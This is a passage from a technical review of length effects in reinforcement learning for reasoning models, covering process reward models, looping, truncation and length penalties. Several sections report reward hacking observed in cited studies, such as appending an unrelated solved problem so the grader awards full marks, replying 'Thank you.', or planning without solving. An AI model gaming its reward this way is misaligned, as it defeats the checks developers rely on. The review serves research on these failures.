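| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, every planning step gets positive credit and every solution step gets negative credit, including steps 4 and 6, which scored well. Training on this answer makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to solve. Stopping after the plan would have scored 2.71, compared with 2.54 for the whole answer.

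PURE gives most of the weight to the worst steps. It replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

and then adds up the new scores as usual. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the total approaches the lowest score in the answer. Every step up to the worst one then gets that lowest score as its credit, and later steps get 0. The table uses $T=1$, while the training runs used 0.1.

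Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human labels of individual steps, then used it to train Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With PURE, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best 7B mathematics model reached 49.3% without seeing any known answers. The same model trained with a verifier on every problem reached 48.3% and took about three times as many steps to match PURE's accuracy on MATH-500.

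### Plans, giant steps and "Thank you."

Cheng and colleagues found three ways models exploited the step scores. The nine-step answer shows how summing these scores leads a model to think without solving the problem. In another example, the model had to compute a sum of trigonometric terms. It wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use. The last step was to add the results, but the model never calculated a number.

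Another exploit was to write the whole solution as one step. The program separated steps at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines. The cause was a baseline that subtracted the average step score of the other answers once for every step, which unintentionally penalized answers with more steps. Suppose an answer's scores add up to 0.6 and the other answers average 0.1 per step. If the answer has two steps, its advantage is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If it has ten, its advantage is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. Cheng and colleagues removed the bias by calculating the baseline over tokens and dividing it by the maximum answer length, which is the same for every answer.

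Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw the same exploit with an earlier method that gives each of an answer's $K$ steps a score of $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, then subtracts the mean $\mu$ of all step scores in the group. They explain that a single correct step earns 1, while ten correct steps earn only a tenth each. However, much of the bias again comes from subtracting an average once per step. Before the subtraction, the scores in an all-correct answer add up to 1 whatever its length. After it, the first step's credit is proportional to $1-K\mu$, so with $\mu=0.1$ it is 0.9 for one step and 0 for ten.

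The last exploit was to write almost nothing. After enough training on step scores alone, models replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty answer. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step using only the question and the text so far. The score can't depend on whether anything follows, so a harmless opening gets a high score even when it is the whole answer.

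PURE also favours stopping early, because another step can lower an answer's minimum score but never raise it. In the nine-step example, the minimum is −0.70 for the whole answer and 0.75 for the plan alone, so the minimum favours stopping early even more clearly than the sum does. PURE probably delays the problem because it gives planning no positive credit in a failed full-length answer. The policy has to sample a very short answer before it can learn that short answers score well. In Cheng and colleagues' main run with step scores alone, this happened at about training step 270, and they saw it in every such experiment.

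A verifier gives "Thank you." a reward of 0. When Cheng and colleagues added verified answers for a random 10% of the problems, the near-empty replies didn't take over, and the 7B mathematics model averaged 53.3%. Nearly all of its lead over the other versions comes from one 40-problem test, where it scored 82.5% and they scored 60%. On the other four tests, the three versions averaged within a point of each other. The verified answers therefore improved stability more than accuracy, but training with the sum collapsed at step 25 with or without them.

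### When the verifier accepts repetition

Even with verified answers, one run collapsed later, in which Cheng and colleagues had doubled the weight of the step scores for a general 7B model. Until step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but this did no visible harm. At step 361, the verifier marked some long, highly repetitive answers correct. By step 365, reward and accuracy had dropped sharply, and answers kept growing until about step 380.

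Cheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding these answers caused the collapse. Giving them a reward of 0 instead of 1 helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition measure didn't detect. Their explanation may still be right if the measure missed too many repetitive answers, but the policy may instead have already been breaking down, with the repetitive answers as an early symptom. The warning came only five updates before the collapse, too late for anyone who checks a run every 50 steps.

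### Splitting steps and adding solved problems

A score based on the share of correct steps pushes towards more steps instead of fewer. Rahman and colleagues tested such a score with a process reward model that writes out its judgment of every step and then a verdict on the whole answer. If it judges $k$ of $n$ steps correct and gives a verdict $y$ of 1 or 0, the reward is

$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

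An answer with one mistake is half correct if it has two steps and 95% correct if it has 20. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, learned to break simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps by training step 270, with separate steps for parts of a single addition. If each version had one wrong step, the longer one would earn only about 0.01 more. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies such differences when every answer in a group gets the same verdict. Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of using the scores, and this one gave the lowest accuracy.

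Long answers can also make the grader less reliable. Another of their methods removed the credit from correct steps in failed answers and from incorrect steps in successful ones. Without a penalty on steps, the number of steps grew throughout training. The process reward model struggled to judge the long solutions and marked few steps as wrong, so the method had little left to correct.

The most damaging exploit arose when Rahman and colleagues rewarded only the final verdict, without step scores, and placed no limits on format. The policy attempted the given problem and then added an unrelated problem with a correct solution. The grader evaluated the added problem and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

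Requiring exactly one marked answer and no text after it stopped the model from padding its answers. With that rule, the verdict was a good training signal, and the model averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% for training with a verifier. A learned score can therefore work well when the designer blocks the easiest ways to pad the answer.

### Rewards for the model's own certainty

Some methods do without a grader and reward the policy for being confident in what it writes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested four such rewards on programming problems. One is the average log-probability of the written tokens:

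$$r=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

The others measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are or how far the most likely token leads the second most likely. All four average over the answer's tokens, so length alone does not raise the score.

At step 10 of training, answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model with a limit of 8,192 tokens averaged about 7,300 tokens. By step 100, they had shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens with the certainty rewards, compared with about 5,300 with GRPO and real program tests. The certainty rewards helped at first, and a model trained with one of them scored 16.6% on the LiveCodeBench programming test at step 30, above GRPO's 15.4% at step 100. But the gains didn't last, and the weakest run had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

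An average log-probability per token can still favour short answers, because reasoning contains many uncertain choices that lower the average. Suppose an answer has 7,000 tokens of reasoning that average −0.3 and a 300-token program that averages −0.05. The whole answer scores −0.29, while the program alone scores −0.05. The model can raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning, even if the program gets worse.

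Endless repetition scores even higher. If the model writes the same program followed by a 7,000-token loop averaging −0.001 per token, the score is about −0.003. This may explain a second set of results in the paper's appendix. With 16 answers per problem, as in the main experiment, three of the four rewards led to answers near the length limit by steps 150 to 170. The two sets of results are consistent only if answers first shrank and then grew, or if they come from different runs. With 8 or 12 answers per problem, those three rewards led to short answers.

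Adjusting the settings didn't remove the problem. Answers shrank at every sampling temperature Jin and colleagues tried. A KL penalty slowed the decline with one reward, but with the other three it led to short answers of about 1,000 to 1,200 tokens instead of answers near the length limit. Runs with fewer answers per problem looked steadier under one of the rewards, but they ended after 70 or 80 steps, before the worst of the collapse in the longer run.

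Confidence becomes a less reliable sign of correctness once training rewards it. Before that, models tend to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. After training, the model was more confident in both, and the gap was smaller. Switching to GRPO at step 50 brought one model to 15.1%, about the same as using GRPO from the start. Switching at step 105 brought it to only 12.0%, although models trained with two of the other rewards recovered almost fully when switched at that step.

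### Rewards for layout, and one bad example

Many projects add small rewards for correct formatting, because these are easy to check and give a weak model something to learn from. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, with a limit of 200 tokens. They rewarded correct answers, the use of certain tags, and the presence of a whole number. Some answers shrank to as few as 10 tokens and contained little except digits. The reward for numbers rose sharply, while correctness got worse. When they added the cosine reward of Yeo and colleagues, the same model wrote up to the 200-token limit instead.

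GRPO makes this exploit more likely in weak models. When every answer in a group is wrong, the formatting rewards alone determine which answers training encourages, however small those rewards are. A 1-billion-parameter Falcon3 model optimized mainly for formatting from the start, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 32.9% to 10.9%.

Layout rewards don't always have this effect. When Xin and colleagues rewarded a 7B mathematics model only for correct format, it kept pace for about 15 steps with a model trained on correctness, then levelled off. It ended with an average of 51.6%, only 1.4 points below the other model. It could already solve many problems and mainly had to learn to format its answers, whereas the small models in Le and colleagues' experiments still had to learn to solve the problems.

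A verifier is also a stand-in, since it checks only the final answer, not the work behind it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on a single problem at a time to test how much damage one problem can do. Problems that the model already solved at least some of the time had fairly stable effects. Problems that it had failed in all eight initial attempts had unpredictable effects, and many lowered its accuracy on other problems, sometimes below its starting level. The harmful problems often caused a collapse only after their effects had built up over training.

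The model probably learned to skip its reasoning because training rewarded lucky guesses. On one geometry problem, it wrote only the final answer, 40, and the verifier marked it correct. GRPO gives a correct answer the largest possible advantage when it is the only correct one in its group, so repeated lucky guesses of this kind would reinforce answering without reasoning.

An error in the stored answer can have the same effect. One problem asks for the cost of 14 days of pills. The pills cost \$41 a day, so the total is \$574, but the data set lists 41 as the answer. The verifier therefore rewards a model that stops after calculating the daily cost and gives 0 to one that continues to the correct total.

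### Reward models that prefer long answers

For open-ended questions, designers often use a reward model trained on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. If people choose the longer answer more often, length helps predict their choice, and the reward model can learn to reward length itself.

By 2023, it was well documented that models exploit learned scores by writing longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the improvement from reinforcement learning on these scores. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the apparent gain in quality from preference training, partly because the judges who measured quality also tended to prefer longer answers.

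Later work tried to separate length from content. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one tied to length and one kept as independent of it as possible, and uses only the second in reinforcement learning. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) instead corrects the evaluation by estimating which answer a judge would prefer if both were equally long. A longer answer is sometimes better, so neither method can treat all extra length as worthless. Cai and colleagues (2025) therefore trained reward models on prompts with explicit length instructions, so that the models would learn to distinguish a request for length from a preference for content.

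Newer reward models write a critique before they choose between two answers, but this doesn't ensure that they choose for good reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such critiques with human reviewers' critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for a specialised 7B reward model. With only two answers, a model can often guess correctly or rely on a surface feature. Length could be such a feature, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

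Scoring the critiques can bring back the incentive to write more. Wang and colleagues considered rewarding recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that a critique covers. In a check on 49 examples, recall agreed with their own labels slightly more often than the alternatives did, but they rejected it because it tends to cause reward hacking. An extra point can raise recall but never lower it, so a model can score well by listing every possible fault. They chose the F1 score, which also falls when a critique includes points the reviewer didn't make. The list of criteria that Yu and colleagues used for audio reasoning had a weakness similar to recall's.

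## Why do models loop or run to the length limit, and how should cut-off answers be scored?

Models sometimes loop because it earns them more reward. A bonus for each token rewards endless text, a penalty that is discounted over time makes it better to delay a wrong answer, and a verifier that marks repetitive answers correct reinforces repetition. But models also loop when nothing in the reward favours it, and many do so before any reinforcement learning, so a designer can't remove these loops by correcting the reward.

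### Loops that no reward caused

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured looping in nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. They chose this strict test because nearly all the extra answers caught by a looser one (10 tokens repeated 10 times) were harmless, such as solutions that kept using the same long expression.

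Looping depends heavily on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the program always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from the model's own probabilities. At temperature 0, with room for 30,000 tokens, the models looped this often:

| Model | How it learned to reason | Answers that loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
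| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | Imitating QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | Imitating QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Imitating o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same, then reinforcement learning | 45% |

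OpenThinker3 1.5B loops in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, loops in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. Consistent with this view, the student looped on 51% of the hardest third of the problems and 13% of the easiest third.

The two Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer but failed to stop, repeating indefinitely that they would give it in plain text.

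### When an easy step beats a useful one

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways that learning errors cause loops. In one, a useful step is hard to learn and a useless one is easy. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to imitate, but the right next step differs from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of $n$ candidates is right.

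If the easy step has probability $p$ in the training text, the student's average loss is

$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

where $q_0$ is the probability it gives the easy step and $q_i$ the probability it gives candidate $i$. The loss is lowest at $q_0=p$ and $q_i=(1-p)/n$. With $p=0.3$ and five candidates, each useful step gets 0.14 and restating keeps its 0.3. At temperature 0 the teacher would always move forward, while the student always restates. Restating then brings it back to the same choice.

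They tested this on a small artificial task, using an 85-million-parameter model trained from scratch. The model had to walk through a graph from a start point to a hub, and from there along one of five paths to a goal. In the training walks, each move went forward with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The model never learned which path to take at the hub. At temperature 0 it bounced between the start and the hub and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, although picking a path at random would have given 20%. When the paths were shorter, the model learned which one to take, and the loops disappeared.

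The same thing seems to happen in real answers. On an AIME problem about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3 1.5B got stuck repeating that each word is its two letters in order. Pipis and colleagues went back to the point where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher at temperature 0.7. Another model judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a key insight, compared with 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 for the teacher and 8 for the student.

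### When the same error keeps returning

A loop can also form when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training walk follows a random one of the five paths and returns to the start after a wrong one. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities are slightly off, and the most probable path on one visit to the hub tends to be the most probable on the next. At temperature 0, the model therefore keeps taking the same wrong path, and it reached the goal only 44% of the time.

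The most likely choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. The second most likely choice also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though the model never took it, which suggests that the model was not just copying its own earlier choice. When the training walks slightly favoured paths not yet tried, the loops disappeared and the model always reached the goal.

Raising the temperature to 1 let the model succeed about 99% of the time in this version, with walks of about 30 steps, as short as a perfect learner's. The higher temperature helped much less when the choice of path was hard to learn. Even after training on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at temperature 1 and needed 67 steps where a perfect learner needs 25. Randomness gets the model out of the loop, but the useful step is still too unlikely, so the model wanders. Similarly,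 the OpenThinker3 students mostly stopped looping at higher temperatures, but their answers remained much longer than their teacher's.

### Does reinforcement learning add loops or remove them?

The closest comparison is between the two Phi-4 models, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Their rates of 43% and 45% differ by about one problem in 60, so there is no sign in this pair that reinforcement learning caused or fixed the loops.

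QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, loops far less than R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, a model of the same size (4% against 37%). Their training data also differed, so this is only weak evidence in favour of reinforcement learning. Pipis and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to be vulnerable to the same errors, because it resembles training a model on the best of several of its own attempts, which the model may not be able to learn perfectly either. They didn't test this.

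Sampling a model at different temperatures is a rough way to find out why it loops. If training rewarded the looping, it should appear at the training temperature and become more common as the reward rises. If the looping comes from learning errors, it should be present before reinforcement learning starts and mostly disappear at temperature 1. Training that samples at temperature 1 therefore produces few loops of this second kind to discourage, and they can return when someone uses the finished model at a lower temperature.

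### How a loop locks

The longer a model loops, the more likely it is to keep looping. In the graph task, Pipis and colleagues made one training walk in a thousand an endless loop. This hardly changed the model's first choices, but after it had repeated the loop several times, the probability of another repetition rose towards 1.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied why models fail to escape repetition loops. A loop repeats the same text, so the chance that it continues is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.999, a loop has a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 tokens, and at 0.9999 the chance is 74%.

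With plain sampling, a model always has some chance of escaping a loop. But many people use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. If the loop's next token alone has a probability of 0.9, every alternative is discarded, including the end token. If this happens at every position, the model can't leave the loop and runs to the length limit. Lowering the temperature before applying top-p makes this easier, because at a temperature of 0.7, an original probability of 0.823 is already enough.

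Chen and Wang gave eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters passages repeated up to 200 times. Between 71% and 100% of the passages locked into a loop under top-p sampling at 0.9, depending on the model. None did under plain sampling. Half of the ordinary sentences had locked after 5 to 71 repetitions.

But a loop can reach the limit without locking. They asked Qwen3 4B for 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At the recommended settings, 59 looped to the limit. Without top-p but at the same temperature of 0.6, 53 still did, and at temperature 1, 24 did.

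Penalizing repeated tokens during generation can break loops, though it does not change the model itself. A penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability threshold at which a loop locks in, whereas one that grows with every repetition eventually forces the model out of the loop. With a growing penalty, 1 of 1,800 structured outputs from five models looped to the limit, and the two models tested on two mathematics tests kept their usual accuracy.

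Reinforcement learning also has a weaker effect on the tokens in a loop as the model grows more certain of them. By the rule for logits, an advantage of −1 pushes down the logit of a written token by one minus its probability. A token near the start of the loop with a probability of 0.4 gets a push of −0.6, while one deep in the loop with a probability of 0.999 gets a push of −0.001. Thousands of these small pushes can still add up, but training discourages each token that led into the loop much more than each token deep inside it. GRPO's division by length then weakens all of these pushes, because looping answers are so long.

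### What the length limit teaches

Every training run has a length limit, and in most runs only that limit penalizes looping, because cut-off answers usually earn 0. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) therefore treats truncation itself as a length penalty, under which a correct answer earns its full reward up to the limit and nothing beyond it.

The limit discourages loops, but it can also teach a model to guess. Suppose a model has used 3,000 of its 4,000 tokens. If it answers now, it is right 30% of the time. With enough tokens to finish its reasoning, it would be right 80% of the time, but only one attempt in four finishes before the limit. The expected reward is then 0.2 for continuing and 0.3 for guessing, so training favours guessing. Without the limit, the expected reward for continuing would be 0.8.

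A cut-off answer may be a loop that would never have ended or a sound solution that needed more tokens. The verifier can't distinguish the two, so designers have to choose one rule for all cut-off answers. They can score them as wrong, give them an extra penalty, leave them out of the update, or apply a penalty that rises as any answer nears the limit.

*DAPO* (2025) introduced the last two. It argues that punishing a sound line of reasoning only for its length adds noise to the reward and confuses the model about whether the reasoning was valid. Its "overlong filtering" removes cut-off answers from the loss. Its "soft overlong punishment" starts at a length below the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the formula, which in the symbols used here is

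$$r\;\leftarrow\; r-w\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\ell-L_{\text{safe}}}{L-L_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $L$ the limit, $L_{\text{safe}}$ the length at which the penalty starts and $w$ its largest size.

### Four treatments of one group

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a question. Three are right, and one of these ends halfway between $L_{\text{safe}}$ and the limit. Three others finish early with a wrong result, and two hit the limit. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the largest penalty is 1. The advantages are:

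| Treatment of cut-off answers | Right, short | Right, near the limit | Wrong, finished | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Extra penalty (scored −1) | +1.12 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Left out of the update | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | none |
| Penalty that rises near the limit | +1.29 | +0.60 | −0.09 | −1.46 |

Scoring cut-off answers as wrong discourages loops as much as it discourages completed but incorrect answers. It encourages the model to stop only to the extent that stopping gives it some chance of being right.

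An extra penalty for cut-off answers pushes the model more strongly to stop before the limit, even with a wrong answer. Training barely discourages the finished wrong answers in this group, because the cut-off answers lower the average reward. If four of the eight answers hit the limit and only one is right, a finished wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.54. Training then rewards giving up before the limit, which is why Tan and colleagues cap the advantage of wrong answers at 0.

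Training from human feedback used this kind of penalty before verifiers were common. In the "EOS trick" for summarisers, a summary that runs past the length limit gets a fixed score of −1. A fixed score suits a learned reward, because reward models learn to score only complete texts. But it only works if −1 is lower than the score of a poor finished summary. If the reward model would give a bad summary −2, the policy gets a higher reward by running past the limit.

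Filtering has the opposite weakness because it doesn't penalize loops. The model gets −0.77 for a finished wrong answer and no penalty for a cut-off one, so running to the limit becomes safer on questions it usually gets wrong.

The rising penalty discourages loops and favours right answers that finish well before the limit. It increases gradually with length, whereas the other treatments lower the reward suddenly. Like the extra penalty, it does almost nothing in this group to correct wrong answers that finish.

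None of these treatments helps when every answer in a group hits the limit, because GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards.

### Filtering suits tight limits

Experiments with filtering give different results at different length limits. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) raised the limit in stages during training. Filtering clearly helped in the first stage, at 8,000 tokens, but the model did better without it in the last, at 32,000. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found substantial benefits with a limit of 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, models trained with filtering tended to write longer answers.

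Punishing cut-off answers does harm when the length limit is tight, because many of them are probably sound. Most answers cut off at a generous limit would never have ended. *Part I* reports that in models already tuned to follow instructions, a growing share of cut-off answers were repetitive and unable to end as reinforcement learning went on. It says the answers that filtering removes at high limits contribute little to learning. But a loop is a useful training example if it gets a negative advantage, and filtering removes it.

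Other results fit only partly. *UloRL* (2025), a project on very long outputs, rejected filtering because answers quickly became longer. It chose to score cut-off answers as wrong, since the more complex rising penalty performed about as well. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* notes that the Skywork-OR1 project saw no clear benefit from filtering, even at 8,000 tokens. *VL Norm* (2025) tried both of DAPO's rules with a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, and neither helped. Of the methods compared, filtering gave the longest answers and the rising penalty the shortest, as the table of advantages would suggest.

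A designer could combine the two approaches by filtering only the cut-off answers that aren't looping. A simple repetition test like that of Pipis and colleagues would detect verbatim loops, but not a model that repeats itself in new words.

### Limits that shorten answers on purpose

A limit is a length penalty, so designers can lower it to make answers shorter. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, trained models with GRPO on 2,470 competition problems, stated the limit in the prompt, and gave 0 to any answer that didn't finish within it. Because a sudden tight limit can damage accuracy, they lowered the limit in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

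Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens and about 40,000 problems, and changed the training algorithm instead. Both groups tested their models with room for about 32,000 tokens. The results on AIME 2024 were:

| Starting model | Method | Accuracy, before and after | Tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | ThinkPrune | 29.4%, 27.1% | 15,484, 5,631 |
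| DeepScaleR 1.5B | ThinkPrune | 40.3%, 36.5% | 9,463, 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | ThinkPrune | 78.8%, 72.5% | 13,822, 7,631 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | DLER | 29.8%, 34.4% | 16,916, 3,551 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | DLER | 55.4%, 55.6% | 13,241, 3,230 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron 8B | DLER, limit of 6,000 | 66.4%, 63.5% | 9,899, 3,867 |

ThinkPrune's claim to halve answer length for a loss of about 2 points comes from the first row. Lowering the limit in rounds helped the two smaller models. DeepScaleR averaged 63.2% on four tests this way and 61.7% when the limit was cut directly to 2,000 tokens, with answers of about the same length. Lowering the limit in rounds didn't help QwQ-32B, whose accuracy fell sharply once its answers became shorter than a certain length.

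ThinkPrune also depends on choosing when to stop training. After each round, Hou and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their original accuracy on earlier AIME problems. This is a sensible safeguard, but it leaves open whether longer training at the same limit would have been stable.

The models Hou and colleagues trained didn't learn to stop by the training limit. After training with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the smallest model still averaged 5,631 tokens per answer on AIME. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that it can still reason at length about hard problems, but some of those tokens could also come from loops. If one answer in ten ran to the test limit of 32,768 tokens, those answers alone would account for about 3,277 tokens of the average.

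### What DLER needed to stay stable

With plain GRPO and a limit of 4,000 tokens, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME kept falling as its answers shortened. Liu and colleagues made three changes. They divided rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, which raised accuracy by about 3 points at the same length. They raised the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. Many of the tokens clipping had held back were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. Finally, they dropped groups whose 16 answers all earned the same reward and sampled new questions to replace them.

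They say batch-wise division helps because truncation makes the reward noisier, and report a variance of 0.40 at a limit of 4,000 tokens and 0.29 at 16,000. But a reward of 0 or 1 can't have a variance much above 0.25. GRPO's normalised advantages have a variance of 1 in a group that contains both rewards and 0 in any other, so these figures may just reflect the proportion of groups that contained both. The improvement in accuracy supports the change better than this explanation does.

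Dropping uniform groups mattered because there were many of them. At the start, all 16 answers earned 0 for nearly half of the questions, mostly because they hit the limit. Later, all 16 were right for close to 40%. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues say that the model had overfitted to easy questions. Uniform groups normally don't change the model, but DLER subtracts the batch's mean as well as the group's. If the program takes the batch mean over tokens, long wrong answers make it negative, and every answer in a uniform group gets a small positive advantage. Training would then further reinforce short right answers to easy questions, as well as groups of loops.

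With all three changes, average length across five tests fell by 69% for the 7B model and 77% for the 1.5B model, and accuracy rose on every test. The 7B model's wrong answers shortened the most. On AIME, they fell from 736 steps to 131, while its right answers fell from 245 to 108, so the limit probably removed many loops as well as unneeded checks.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters more than the form of the length penalty. With the same training recipe, more elaborate penalties changed the tradeoff between length and accuracy but didn't clearly beat simple truncation. Truncation also took less compute, because the model never generates text beyond the limit.

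The limit may still have reduced accuracy, even though scores rose. The R1-Distill models had learned only by imitation, so almost any reinforcement learning could improve them. DeepScaleR 1.5B, the same small model after ordinary reinforcement learning, scored 40.3% on AIME 2024 in tests by Hou and colleagues, compared with 34.4% for DLER, though its answers were far longer. Models that were already well trained lost accuracy under both methods. Liu and colleagues attribute the Nemotron model's loss to public training problems that were too easy for it. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down, to the original model, which then scored 66.7% with 5,013 tokens.

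### A training score under a 4,096-token limit

A tight limit also makes the training score harder to interpret. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees the correct solution and guides the model's own answers token by token. Self-distillation makes answers much shorter. When the copy saw the full solution and the limit was 20,480 tokens, self-distillation cut a 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%.

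When Kim and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, self-distillation's training score rose quickly, while GRPO's rose slowly and caught up only later. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, however, GRPO did better throughout and self-distillation levelled off. Kim and colleagues think self-distillation led early in training because more of its short answers finished within the limit. Under a tight limit, a training score can therefore rise because more answers fit, even if the model is no better at solving the problems.

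## When is a shorter answer an improvement, and when is it a collapse?

A model that halves the length of its answers may have dropped either repetition or necessary steps. Fatemi and colleagues think much of the text is unnecessary. They argue that answers grow during reinforcement learning as a by-product of reducing the loss, and that accuracy improves for other reasons. They therefore propose training first on hard problems, to improve the model's reasoning, and then on problems it solves at least occasionally, to make it concise. Many other researchers think the extra text improves accuracy, so they see a large fall in length as a loss of reasoning.

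As evidence, Fatemi and colleagues compare the average lengths of right and wrong answers, in tokens:

| Model and test | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3,518 | 11,519 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 3,204 | 10,436 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2024 | 932 | 1,333 |

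Each average covers all the problems in a test, so it mixes the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. The smallest model's correct answers are twice as long on AIME as on MATH-500, so it writes more on harder problems even when it succeeds. Harder problems are also answered wrongly more often. Wrong answers could therefore be longer on average even if extra length helped on every problem.

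Suppose a model answers an easy problem and a hard one 100 times each:

| Problem | Length | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 tokens | 50 | 45 |
| Easy | 2,000 tokens | 50 | 48 |
| Hard | 8,000 tokens | 50 | 5 |
| Hard | 10,000 tokens | 50 | 10 |

On both problems, the longer answers are right more often. Yet the right answers average about 2,600 tokens and the wrong ones about 8,400.

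Loops widen the length gap between wrong and correct answers, because an answer that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit is both very long and wrong. Fatemi and colleagues write that a model that can no longer reach the right answer often repeats itself endlessly.

A fairer comparison would be between right and wrong answers to the same problem. The data would allow this, since the smallest model answered each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 eight times, but the published table gives only pooled averages. Even if wrong answers to the same problem were longer, that wouldn't show that length causes errors, since a model may write more because it has already made a mistake. Experiments that change answer length and retest the same problems are more informative.

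### Growth on problems the model already solves

Some of the added length appears to be a by-product. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at problems on which every sampled answer was right at the start of training. GRPO gives all the answers in such a group an advantage of zero, and there was no KL penalty, so these problems provided no training signal. The model's answers to them still grew longer. The same happened when the researchers trained the model to imitate example answers instead.

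The growth appeared on both training and test problems, but the test problems are stronger evidence. A model that solves a training problem every time at the start can later get it wrong, which produces a nonzero advantage, so updates on that problem could have lengthened its answers. Test problems are never used in updates, so their answers must have grown because of what the model learned from other problems.

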